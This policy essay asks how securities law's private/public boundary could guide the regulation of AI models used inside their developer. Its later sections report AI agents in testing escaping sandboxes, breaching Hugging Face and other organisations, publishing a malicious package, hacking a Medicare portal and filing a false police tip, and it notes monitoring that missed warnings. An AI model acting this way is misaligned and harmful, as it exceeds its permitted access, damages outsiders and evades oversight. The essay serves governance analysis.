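# Regulating AI models used only inside their developer: what securities law teaches about leakage into public exposure

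## Internal AI use and the private side of securities law

AI developers usually use a new model internally before releasing it. Staff have it write code, run experiments and produce data for training later models. This period lasts weeks or months, and some models are never released. Internal use matters legally because most of a developer's duties begin only at release.

US securities law has drawn a similar boundary since 1933, between private and public sales of shares. A company that sells its shares privately avoids duties it would owe if it sold them to the public, and further rules keep those shares from being resold to the public soon afterwards. Can similar rules guide the treatment of AI models that developers use only internally? The question mainly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

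### Internal and external deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that the system must be in working use, which excludes tools still in development. External deployment is making a model available to anyone outside the developer, whether a few partners or the public. Anthropic therefore deployed Claude Mythos Preview externally when it gave the model to a small group of partner organisations in April 2026, even though it declined to offer it generally.

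Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks" inside a lab, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. They argue that a definition requiring exclusive internal use would leave out models that do safety-critical work inside the lab and are also sold to customers.

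That worry is fair, but the usual definition can address it if applied to each deployment separately rather than to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two deployments of the same weights: Fable 5 is available to the general public with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5 is available to a few vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. A version that only staff can use would be a third deployment, and it would stay internal whatever happened to the other two.

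Models can stay inside their developer for weeks or months. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to staff on February 24, 2026, according to the model's system card (the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model). It announced the model six weeks later, on April 7. Before then, outsiders learned of the model only through a data leak that Fortune (2026) reported on March 26.

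Other models have no planned release date. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic staff heavily use a model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos and that the company has no current plans to release. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. Of the 20 participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) who gave a clear view on what labs would do with models capable of AI research, half expected labs to keep them internal and a fifth expected public deployment. The sample is small, and participants also pointed to commercial pressure to release models.

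### What changes when a model stays inside

A model sold to the public usually has content filters, limits on use and training to refuse harmful requests. Kwon and Casper write that inside the company, developers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Stix and colleagues suggested in 2025 that internal models might run with weaker safeguards, but they called their account speculative because outsiders had so little information.

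The evidence since then is mixed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew on the company's August 2026 risk report. The chats took place over eleven months. But developers have also begun to add safeguards for internal use. Before opening Mythos Preview to general staff use, Anthropic held its first 24-hour review of a model's behaviour, to check that the model would not damage internal infrastructure.

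OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists encryption of the model's stored copies, alignment tests that can block internal use, an initial period of restricted access, and monitoring of all work in which the model uses tools, with alerts to people who can stop it. OpenAI then based its monitoring of customers' use on the internal system, so internal use had this safeguard first. It is reasonable to assume that internal use has fewer safeguards, but that is not always true. OpenAI's own policy, the Preparedness Framework, required the protections for Astra, and the company tightened its controls after models in testing escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and breached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, as Axios recalled in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

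Permissions differ more sharply. A customer's chatbot cannot run code on the developer's servers. According to Kwon and Casper, an internal research system may read the company's private code, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, and employees may be able to rewrite its instructions. In its risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic warns that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Such damage could also reach the public, since the same company builds the next model that the public will use.

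Internal use also lacks outside observers. Once a model is on the market, users complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors examine it. Kwon and Casper hold that internal deployment produces no such signals, so regulators learn only what the company chooses to tell them. "No signals" is a little too strong after 2026, because the Mythos leak and the breach at Hugging Face were both signals, and Anthropic published a full system card for a model it was not offering generally. But regulators cannot rely on accidents and voluntary publications.

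Kwon and Casper trace the legal gap to AI rules inheriting product regulation's assumption that risk begins when a product enters the market. Securities law also attaches its central duty to a sale, but unlike most product rules, it has long dealt with private sales that turn out to be public.

### The Securities Act of 1933

A security is a financial claim that its holder can usually resell, such as a share (part ownership of a company) or a bond (a loan to the company). The issuer, normally the company itself, creates the security and first sells it.

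The value of a share depends on the company's debts, contracts, prospects and management, which the issuer knows about and the buyer mostly does not. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress chose to require disclosure rather than have officials decide which investments were good enough to sell. An issuer that wants to sell to the public must first file a registration statement describing its business, finances, management and risks. These filings went to the Federal Trade Commission in the Act's first year and have gone to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) since 1934. The SEC reviews the disclosure but does not rate the investment. A company may sell a very bad investment to the public if it describes it truthfully, because the law leaves the decision to a buyer who has the facts and can refuse.

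Section 5 imposes the duty. Under the U.S. Code, it is unlawful for any person to use interstate commerce or the mails to sell a security unless "a registration statement is in effect" for it. *Prohibitions relating to interstate commerce and the mails*, an entry in the online legal database OpenJurist, counts 990 decisions that apply this provision.

Notice how wide the rule is. It covers "any person", so on its own it would stop a retired teacher from selling ten shares of an unregistered company to a neighbour. Congress narrowed it with exemptions, which are legal grounds for selling without registration that a seller loses if the conditions are not met. Two of them matter most here, and both appear in the U.S. Code's *Exempted transactions* (2019):

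- Section 4(a)(1) exempts "transactions by any person other than an issuer, underwriter, or dealer". This frees ordinary traders such as the teacher. A dealer is someone in the business of trading securities, and has a separate exemption with its own waiting periods.
- Section 4(a)(2) exempts "transactions by an issuer not involving any public offering". This is the basis for private placements, in which an issuer sells to selected buyers without registering.

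Section 4(a)(2) does not define a public offering. In *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953), the Supreme Court based the distinction between public and private offerings on whether the buyers can fend for themselves without the protection of registration.

Both provisions exempt transactions rather than securities, so reselling a share can require registration even if its issuer lawfully sold it without registration. The same logic supports judging each deployment of an AI model separately, though this parallel is an inference that none of these authors draws.

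### How a quick resale would defeat registration

Suppose a company wants to raise $10 million without publishing its accounts. It sells one million shares at $10 each to one investment fund. The fund has analysts and lawyers and has seen the company's books, so the sale looks like a private placement under Section 4(a)(2). A week later the fund sells the shares at $12 each to ten thousand members of the public, in lots of 100.

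Taken separately, each step seems lawful. The company made no public offering, since it dealt with one experienced buyer. The fund is not the issuer and, we assume, not a dealer, so it claims the ordinary trader's exemption in Section 4(a)(1). Together, the two steps leave the company with $10 million, the fund with a $2 million profit, and ten thousand people with shares in a business about which nobody has filed anything, which is the outcome Section 5 exists to prevent. If this worked, any issuer could avoid registration by selling to a wealthy buyer who quickly resold the shares to the public.

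The Act blocks this manoeuvre through its definition of "underwriter". The word usually means a bank that helps a company sell its shares, but in the statute it also covers anyone who buys securities from an issuer with a view to passing them on to the public. The fund fits that description, so it cannot use Section 4(a)(1). The company's sale to the fund now looks like the first step in a public offering, which Section 4(a)(2) does not cover. Buyers of securities sold in breach of Section 5 can sue the seller for their money back with interest.

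Much then depends on what the fund intended when it bought, which is hard to prove. The SEC's Rule 144 eases the difficulty by setting conditions, including a minimum holding period, under which a reseller does not count as an underwriter. Sales from one private holder to another are also awkward under the statute, because Section 4(a)(2) covers only issuers and Section 4(a)(1) is risky for a seller who might count as an underwriter. *Legal Issues for Broker-Dealers in Relation to Private Secondary Market Trading* (Culhaci and Wink, 2025) describes the solution practitioners use, known as "Section 4(a)(1½)", which combines principles from both exemptions. This customary exemption appears nowhere in the statute and leaves brokers with some uncertainty.

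### The comparison and its authorship

Others have already looked to financial regulation for ideas about AI. The AI Disclosures Project, a research programme at the Social Science Research Council in New York, uses corporate financial reporting as a model for what AI companies should disclose. Dorna Moini argues in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars* that such companies should publish audited accounts, major contracts and details of their governance even if they never list on a stock exchange. Moini proposes changing Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires some private companies to report to the public once they have enough shareholders and assets. Both concern what the public may know about a company, not whether the company is using a particular model internally.

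A web search found no published work that compares AI models in internal use with privately sold securities, although one search could have missed some. Papers on internal deployment use other comparisons. Stix and colleagues draw on rules for biological agents, new chemicals, pesticides, experimental aircraft and several other hazardous technologies, and Kwon and Casper point to nuclear plants and drug trials. The comparison with securities is therefore an inference from sources that do not make it, as is every later step from a securities rule to an AI rule unless it is credited to a named author.

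In an early objection, Moini calls securities law "the wrong tool" for AI safety. That would be hard to dispute if the proposal were for developers to file SEC forms about their models, because a quarterly report on revenue would not reveal that a model can break out of a test environment. But a legislature can copy the way securities law polices a boundary, which is the interest here, without copying its forms.

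The developer roughly corresponds to the issuer, the frontier model to the security, and public release to a public offering. Public obligations take the place of registration. These are the duties a developer owes because outsiders are exposed, such as disclosure, incident notice, outside audit or remedy. Leakage, the counterpart of the fund's resale, is any path by which a model kept inside its developer comes to affect people or systems outside it.

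Internal use is harder to compare to a private placement, because in a private placement the shares leave the issuer and go to chosen buyers. That is closer to what Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to its partners. Purely internal use is more like a company holding shares it has issued to no one. The Securities Act imposes no duties on such a company, and has no reason to, because unsold shares do nothing. A model in internal use is constantly writing code and running experiments, so the case for some duty before any transfer is stronger for models than for shares.

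Leakage can also happen without anything like a seller. The fund in the example decided to resell and made money from it, so the law can regulate an identifiable party based on its purpose. At Hugging Face, the models crossed the boundary without anyone passing them on, so a rule based on the buyer's intent would have no one to apply to.

Those at risk are also in a different position. Disclosure protects a share buyer who can read the filing and decide not to buy. Hugging Face had no deal with OpenAI over the models in testing, so advance disclosure might have helped it prepare its defences but would not have let it opt out.

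## Who counts as inside: the test of who needs protection

In *SEC v. Ralston Purina*, the 1953 case behind the "fend for themselves" test, a company had sold shares only to its own staff. The company lost because keeping an offer inside one organisation does not make it private.

### Stock for "key employees"

Ralston Purina made animal feed and cereals and had about 7,000 employees across the United States and Canada. Between 1947 and 1951 it sold them nearly $2 million of its stock without registering it, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Ralston Purina Co* (1953). Each year the company authorised sales to employees who asked, unprompted, to buy. There were 243 buyers in 1947, 20 in 1948, 414 in 1949 and 411 in 1950, and another 165 employees had applied in 1951 when the SEC's lawsuit interrupted the offer. The company kept no record of who was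 offered shares, but the estimate for 1951 was 500 employees, or about 7% of the workforce.

Ralston Purina conceded that an offer to all its employees would be public, but argued that it had dealt only with "key employees". Its definition was loose enough to include anyone eligible for promotion or "sympathetic to management". The buyers, who lived in more than fifty towns, included a bakeshop foreman, an electrician, a stenographer and a veterinarian. The lowest-paid buyers in 1950 earned about $2,435 a year.

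Both lower courts sided with the company. They asked whether it had a sensible reason for choosing these buyers, and decided it did because it wanted the people running the business to own part of it. This approach came from a 1938 appeals case, in which Judge Denman said that an offering to all redheaded men would still be public, because hair colour has no sensible relation to the purpose of the selection.

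The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, with two justices dissenting. Justice Clark reasoned from the Act's purpose of informing investors and from a 1933 House committee report, which said the exemptions covered transactions where there was "no practical need" for the law. He concluded that the exemption depends on whether the people affected need the law's protection. An offer counts as private if the buyers are "shown to be able to fend for themselves". Ralston Purina had not shown that its electricians and stenographers had access to the kind of information a registration statement contains, so they needed protection as much as the general public did. An offering to executives might be different, since their positions give them that information.

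The SEC wanted the Court to hold that any offering to a substantial number of people is public. Clark declined, but said the SEC could use numbers to decide which sales to investigate. He put the burden of proof on the issuer claiming the exemption and held that its motives, however good, are irrelevant. He also noted that an employer has "obvious opportunities for pressure and imposition" over its staff. This concern is about whether employees can comfortably say no, which is separate from how much they know.

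### From judgment to fixed classes

The test is hard to plan around because an issuer cannot be sure, before it sells, that a court will agree every buyer could fend for themselves. If the court disagrees, the issuer may have to refund the buyers. In 1982 the SEC adopted Regulation D, which lets issuers rely on classes of buyer that they can check. Under Rule 506 (eCFR, *Exemption for limited offers and sales without regard to dollar amount*), a sale that meets the rule's conditions counts as one "not involving any public offering".

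eCFR's *Regulation D* defines the main class, the accredited investor. The issuer needs only a reasonable belief that a buyer is accredited. Rule 144A, which governs resales to large institutions, defines a stricter class, the qualified institutional buyer. The SEC (2022) measures these institutions by the securities they own and invest, excluding securities issued by affiliated companies.

| Class | Buyer | Criterion |
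|---|---|---|
| Accredited investor | Individual, by wealth | Net worth above $1 million, alone or with a spouse or partner, not counting the main home |
| Accredited investor | Individual, by income | Above $200,000 in each of the last two years, or $300,000 with a spouse or partner, with the same expected this year |
| Accredited investor | Company, charity or partnership | Total assets above $5 million, unless it exists just to buy these securities |
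| Qualified institutional buyer | Most institutions | At least $100 million in securities |
| Qualified institutional buyer | Registered securities dealer | At least $10 million in securities |
| Qualified institutional buyer | Bank | At least $100 million in securities and an audited net worth of at least $25 million |

The issuer's directors and executive officers are accredited because of their position, regardless of their wealth, which turns Clark's remark about executives into a fixed rule. Ordinary employees don't get accredited status from their jobs.

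Under Rule 506(b) of Regulation D, an issuer that sells to non-accredited buyers must give them prescribed information about the business, but it need not give accredited buyers any. The apparent reason is that wealthy buyers can demand the accounts, pay someone to read them or absorb the loss.

Wealth is a crude substitute for knowledge. Someone who inherits $2 million qualifies as an accredited investor even if they know nothing about investing, while an economics professor with modest savings and a salary of $150,000 does not. The SEC has been trying to improve the measure for decades. When designing Rule 144A, it replaced a test of total assets with one based on securities holdings, which it expected to identify experienced institutions more precisely. An order issued alongside the SEC's *Accredited Investor Definition* (2020) admitted holders of three securities licences. On September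 30, 2026, the SEC (2026) asked for comments on admitting people who pass a new exam or hold a qualification such as an accountant's licence.

The dollar limits for individuals are also outdated. They have not changed since the 1980s, as the law firm Taft notes in *U.S. House of Representatives Passes Bill To Expand Definition of “Accredited Investor”*, while prices have more than tripled. The House bill would adjust the limits for inflation every five years, but the Senate had not passed it when Taft wrote.

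The older test remains a fallback to the fixed classes. An issuer that misses a condition of Rule 506(b) can still argue that its buyers were able to fend for themselves. But an issuer that meets every condition loses the protection of Regulation D if it does so as part of a scheme to evade registration.

### Carrying the test over to AI

*Ralston Purina* was about shares, so applying it to AI models is an inference. The argument would run as follows:

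1. An exemption from public obligations is justified when the people exposed can protect themselves.
2. Internal use of a frontier model exposes certain people.
3. So internal use deserves an exemption only if those people can protect themselves.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because premise 1 gives one good reason for an exemption and the conclusion treats it as the only one. The House committee that Clark quoted gave a second reason, that in some transactions "the public benefits are too remote". An AI developer could give the same reason for a model that only sorts expense claims on a computer with no network connection. Duties to protect outsiders from that model would achieve almost nothing, whether or not the outsiders could look after themselves.

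The first premise should therefore say that an exemption is justified only when the people exposed can protect themselves or the exposure is too slight to be worth regulating. The conclusion needs the same allowance for slight exposure. That allowance also keeps the argument from covering all the software a company runs for itself, since almost any of it could harm somebody under some circumstances.

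### People who never dealt with the developer

The second premise strains the comparison more, because outsiders such as Hugging Face cannot opt out of the exposure as Ralston Purina's employees could.

A critic could object that the Securities Act protects the parties to a bargain, so we can't learn from it how to handle harm to strangers. The opinion gives this objection some support, since Clark wrote that the inquiry should focus on "the need of the offerees", the people who receive the offer. The Act also doesn't protect the suppliers of a company that fails or the people who live next to its factory. Contract law, environmental law and negligence law cover them, and the critic could argue that these should cover the victims of an internal model too.

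Nothing in the test of who needs protection limits it to buyers. Clark wrote of the "class of persons affected". In a share offering, those are mainly the people who might buy. A model that can act on outside systems affects more people, and the same test applies to them.

This reply is right about whom to consider. Fending for yourself takes knowledge and the freedom to refuse, and Clark's remark about pressure suggests that he cared about both. Ralston Purina's electrician knew too little about the company's finances but could decline the shares, though doing so might have hurt his standing with his boss. A stranger usually does not know that an internal model exists and cannot decline its effects. It would be odd to protect the electrician on these grounds and leave out the stranger, who has less control.

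But the test works differently once it includes strangers. In securities law, it separates buyers who can protect themselves from those who cannot. Almost no strangers can protect themselves from a model they have never heard of, so their abilities no longer distinguish one case from another. Cases differ instead in how likely the model is to reach outsiders and how much damage it could do. Securities lawyers seldom have to ask about this, because an offer exposes the person who receives it. For AI, it is the main question, and the evidence will come mostly from security engineers.

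The test also leaves open what kind of protection strangers need. Disclosure would help only those who can strengthen their defences after a warning, and even they may struggle. Three cybersecurity organisations concluded in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. The report concerns human attackers, but defenders would be just as slow to patch flaws that a developer's own escaped model could exploit with similar skills. Strangers therefore need developers to have duties that don't depend on strangers' consent, such as limiting what the model can reach, giving prompt notice of an incident and paying compensation.

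### Employees, contractors and evaluators

Employment did not make Ralston Purina's staff insiders under the Act, and it should not decide who counts as an insider at an AI developer either. The researchers who train and test a model are like the executives in Justice Clark's opinion, because they have seen the test results and know how the model fails. A recruiter at the same company who uses the model to draft emails is closer to the stenographer. The developer can easily fix a lack of knowledge by showing all staff its test results before they start using the model. It is harder to ensure that staff are free to refuse if the company expects everyone to use the model every day.

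In June 2026 the US government divided Anthropic's workforce by nationality rather than by need for protection. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to comply. The government has since lifted the controls on Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

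Judge Denman's remark about redheaded men applies to nationality, which has some relation to keeping a technology away from foreign states but none to whether a researcher understands the model well enough to work with it safely. A person can therefore be an insider under one rule and an outsider under another, so a law on internal use would have to define "insider" for its own purpose.

The case for treating contractors as insiders is weaker than it is for employees. Contractors may see few internal documents, and they may lose the work if they object to it. Under the *Ralston Purina* approach, their contract would not prove they were insiders, and the developer would have to show what they had known. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which gives approved security professionals versions of its models with fewer blocks, already takes similar care with customers' contractors.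 A company seeking access for offensive testing cannot simply cover the outside testers it relies on, and the testing firm should apply separately. Anthropic would therefore have trouble explaining why its own contractors should automatically count as insiders.

Outside evaluators are a case where the test and the usual definition of internal deployment give different results. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work, to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute so that they could test its abilities and safeguards. Both are outside the company, so this was external deployment. An exemption still makes sense, because few organisations are better able to handle such a model, and developers would have a reason to avoid independent testing if it brought every duty of a public release.

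The exemption should have a condition, though, because skilled evaluators can still lack the information they need. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, finds no shared understanding of what counts as adequate access for evaluators. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. Clark's executives had information because of their jobs, whereas evaluators get only what the developer chooses to give them. A rule could exempt sharing a model with evaluators only if the developer also gives them its own test results and technical documents.

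### Project Glasswing

The largest of these cases is the group of organisations to which Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and adds "over 40 additional organizations" without naming them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the first group at "roughly 50" and announces about 150 more in over 15 countries. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) gives a figure of about 40, which probably leaves out the launch partners.

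Microsoft can plainly fend for itself. Like a qualified institutional buyer, it has expert staff and enough bargaining power to get answers from Anthropic. A small charity that maintains widely used free software is less certain to pass the test. Anthropic required the 150 newcomers to meet its security requirements first, but it did not select them mainly for their ability to cope. It wrote that they share one feature, which is that a successful attack on their code "could be catastrophic". That is a good reason to help an organisation, but it does not prove that the organisation can manage the model's risks, and under *Ralston Purina* Anthropic's good motive would not make up for the lack of proof.

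The people who depend on the partners had no part in the arrangement, but many of them could suffer if a partner let the model be stolen or a rogue employee misused it. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. A partner's strength protects these people only if the partner also uses the model carefully.

People outside the circle also stand to gain from the partners' access. Anthropic said in June that its first partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and every flaw a partner repairs makes that partner's users safer. A person left out of a private placement may miss a good investment but carries none of its risk. An organisation left out of Project Glasswing, however, still runs software that attackers may soon probe with similar models, and has to defend it without Mythos. Organisations spent two months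 lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). So a law cannot assume, as securities law can, that keeping people out of the circle protects them.

Under Clark's test, growing from about 50 partners to about 200 would not by itself have made the release public, because he refused to set a numerical limit. But the test is harder to apply to larger groups. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber capabilities, and it could hardly assess each one individually.

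### When the seller writes the classes

Securities law took 29 years to get from *Ralston Purina* to Regulation D. Anthropic went from choosing partners individually to publishing general criteria in six months. Since October 2026 its verification programme has had three classes:

- Defense Access is for defensive security work and is open to individuals as well as organisations.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission, and allows up to 75 users.
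- Specialized Access allows up to 25 users and covers attacks on critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. The members of Project Glasswing move into this class.

To apply for Red Team Access, an established testing firm can offer as evidence a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published software flaw. It must also attest to background checks and to controls on its devices and networks. OpenAI is less specific about its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. It weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security for others, and it warns that a purchase alone does not guarantee access to its specialised cyber model.

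These criteria assess competence and precautions directly, which makes them better designed than a $1 million test. Accredited status is meant to protect unsuitable buyers from investments that could hurt them, whereas verification is meant to protect third parties from applicants who could hurt them with dangerous models. Developers therefore already consider third parties when they select users, which makes it harder for them to argue that third parties are irrelevant to internal use.

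The weakness is that Anthropic and OpenAI define their own classes of user, judge the applicants and earn money from those they admit. In securities law, the SEC defines the classes of investor and takes public comment on changes, so an issuer only has to check whether a buyer fits. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, described developers' access decisions as ad hoc and opaque. They wanted developers to publish how they assess each kind of user and each kind of access, and to commit in advance to conditions for granting or withdrawing access.

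Anthropic's published criteria partly address this. RUSI also asks what recourse is available to those who are excluded. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but they reapply to the same company that rejected them.

Clark's rule on the burden of proof would help here, especially for purely internal use, where there are no applicants to complain. A developer that wanted an exemption would have to show a regulator who is exposed to its model, and why those people can protect themselves or the exposure is negligible. The developer has the test results and activity logs, and an outsider cannot prove that a model it has never heard of is dangerous. For staff and partners, the developer could meet the burden with records of who had access and what it told them, which Ralston Purina failed to keep for its offers. For strangers, it would need evidence about what the model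 can reach from inside the company.

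## How internal use reaches outsiders

The agents that broke into Hugging Face left traces on its servers, but a model used only inside its developer can also affect outsiders in ways that are harder to see. A thief can copy the model, code it wrote can go into a product that millions of people use, or it can find a flaw in widely used software. A regulator would have to treat these cases differently because they differ in whether outsiders can detect them and whether the developer can reverse them.

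### Five kinds of leakage

The division below is an inference from the incidents of 2026. The companies involved do not use it.

| Kind | What crosses the boundary | What an outsider could observe | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | More people get to use the model, which stays on the developer's computers | Usually an announcement, or new users who talk about it | Mostly. The developer can switch access off, but what users have already done with the model stands |
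| Copies | The model's weights, through theft or transfer | Usually nothing, until someone uses or publishes the copy | No, unless whoever holds the copy deletes it |
| Outputs | Code, decisions or trained successors that enter the developer's public products | The product, but not which model made it | Partly. The developer can patch code or withdraw a successor, but past harm remains |
| Actions | An agent's operations on outside systems | Traces in the victim's records, if the victim looks | Sometimes. Victims can change passwords and remove files, but cannot make exposed data secret again |
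| Findings | Knowledge about something outsiders depend on | Nothing, until someone discloses the finding or uses it | No, although outsiders can replace whatever the finding endangers |

A model's actions bypass the release process that normally gives staff a chance to check its outputs. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and published it on a public registry, and 15 outside systems ran it. This was an action rather than an output, even though outsiders ran code the model had written, because nobody at Anthropic chose to publish the package.

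Findings can affect a wider group of people than outputs do. A bug in a chatbot's code harms people who use the chatbot, but a newly discovered flaw in encryption endangers everyone who relies on that encryption, including people who have never heard of the developer.

One incident can reach outsiders in more than one way. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, which was an action. In the process they also discovered a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, which was a finding, and OpenAI reported it to that company.

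Only access and copies resemble the resale of a privately sold share, because in both cases someone new gets hold of the asset. Securities law's general test of who needs protection can still be applied to outputs, actions and findings, but its resale rules don't directly fit them.

### Access, copies and outputs

Developers usually widen access in steps. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to its own staff, then to about 50 organisations, and then to about 200. In September, OpenAI said it would release Astra broadly but at first limit its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). So a model can be public for one purpose and restricted for another. A developer could give a single customer access for months without anyone else knowing, though it can hardly hide a general release.

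Access is also the easiest kind of exposure to reverse. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, the company could switch them off for every customer because they ran on systems it controlled.

A developer can notice when a customer misuses its model and close the account, because the customer has to send requests to the developer. It has no such control over a stolen copy. Whoever has the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it to stop refusing requests. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, which thezvi quotes in *Claude 4 You*, set one standard for making weights harder to steal and another for limiting what customers could do with the model. Lawful transfers are less dangerous, but when a contract requires a partner to delete the weights later, the developer may have only the partner's word that no copy remains.

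No developer has reported losing control of model weights in the incidents described below. Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out in the cases the company reported in July. This is mildly reassuring, but a competent thief would try to leave no sign, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has stolen a model.

Outputs are probably the most common and least dramatic kind of leakage. Every time a developer ships code that an internal model wrote, that model has some effect on outsiders. None of the incidents below is an output leak, but this too is weak evidence that such leaks are rare, since a customer who finds a bug can't tell which model wrote the code.

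Trained successors are harder to check than code. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced it. Investigators established this from records afterwards. If an internal model helps train a public one, for example by grading its answers, bad behavior could pass to the public model without being noticed at the time. This is an inference, and OpenAI does not report a case of it.

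### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Most of the documented incidents involved actions, and they arose in different settings. In internal testing, a developer runs a model to train it or measure its abilities. In internal operational use, staff use the model for their own work. In outside evaluation, evaluators run the model on their own systems with the developer's permission.

The Hugging Face incident happened during internal testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to a research model that the company never meant to release, and to a lesser extent to GPT-5.6 Sol. On July 9, an agent took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Over the following days, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform.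 GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had used four accounts on four other services.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. On July 21 OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible. It later deactivated and encrypted the research model.

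One of OpenAI's teams saw an agent reach the internet against the rules in late May, about six weeks before the Hugging Face breach. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI already had software that read its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not use it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

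### Anthropic's tests and three outside organisations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

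In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from one company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5's malicious package was available for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from there to get further into that company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's web application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

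Anthropic began the review on July 23, identified all three incidents the next day, notified the organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organisations it had reached by then had noticed nothing. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that a later search brought the total to four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The tests still count as internal because Anthropic was evaluating its own models, but they show that the separation between a developer's internal use and the public can depend on a contractor's systems.

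Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, since it had told Claude that the targets were simulated and that there was no internet access. But when Anthropic edited the record of one test to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, which partly undercuts this explanation. The distinction is important for training better models, but it matters much less to the company whose database Opus 4.7 opened, because the intrusion was the same either way.

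### The Medicare portal and the false murder tip

Neither of the next two agents had instructions to attack anything. OpenAI had asked one of them to research medical spending. On June 19, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, retrieved public and non-public data, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

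Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the message about 36 hours later, and it reached the Prime Minister's office a week after that. The government had made the breach public by September 24, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported it.

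The Australian side was also slow, but its delay was short compared with OpenAI's. Services Australia saw the email 84 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the incident and at least 29 more to report it.

The other agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, already on sale to the public. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip, claiming to remember someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page contained no description. The police said the tip was flagged as spam and nobody investigated it. They also criticised Anthropic for taking two months to detect and report it.

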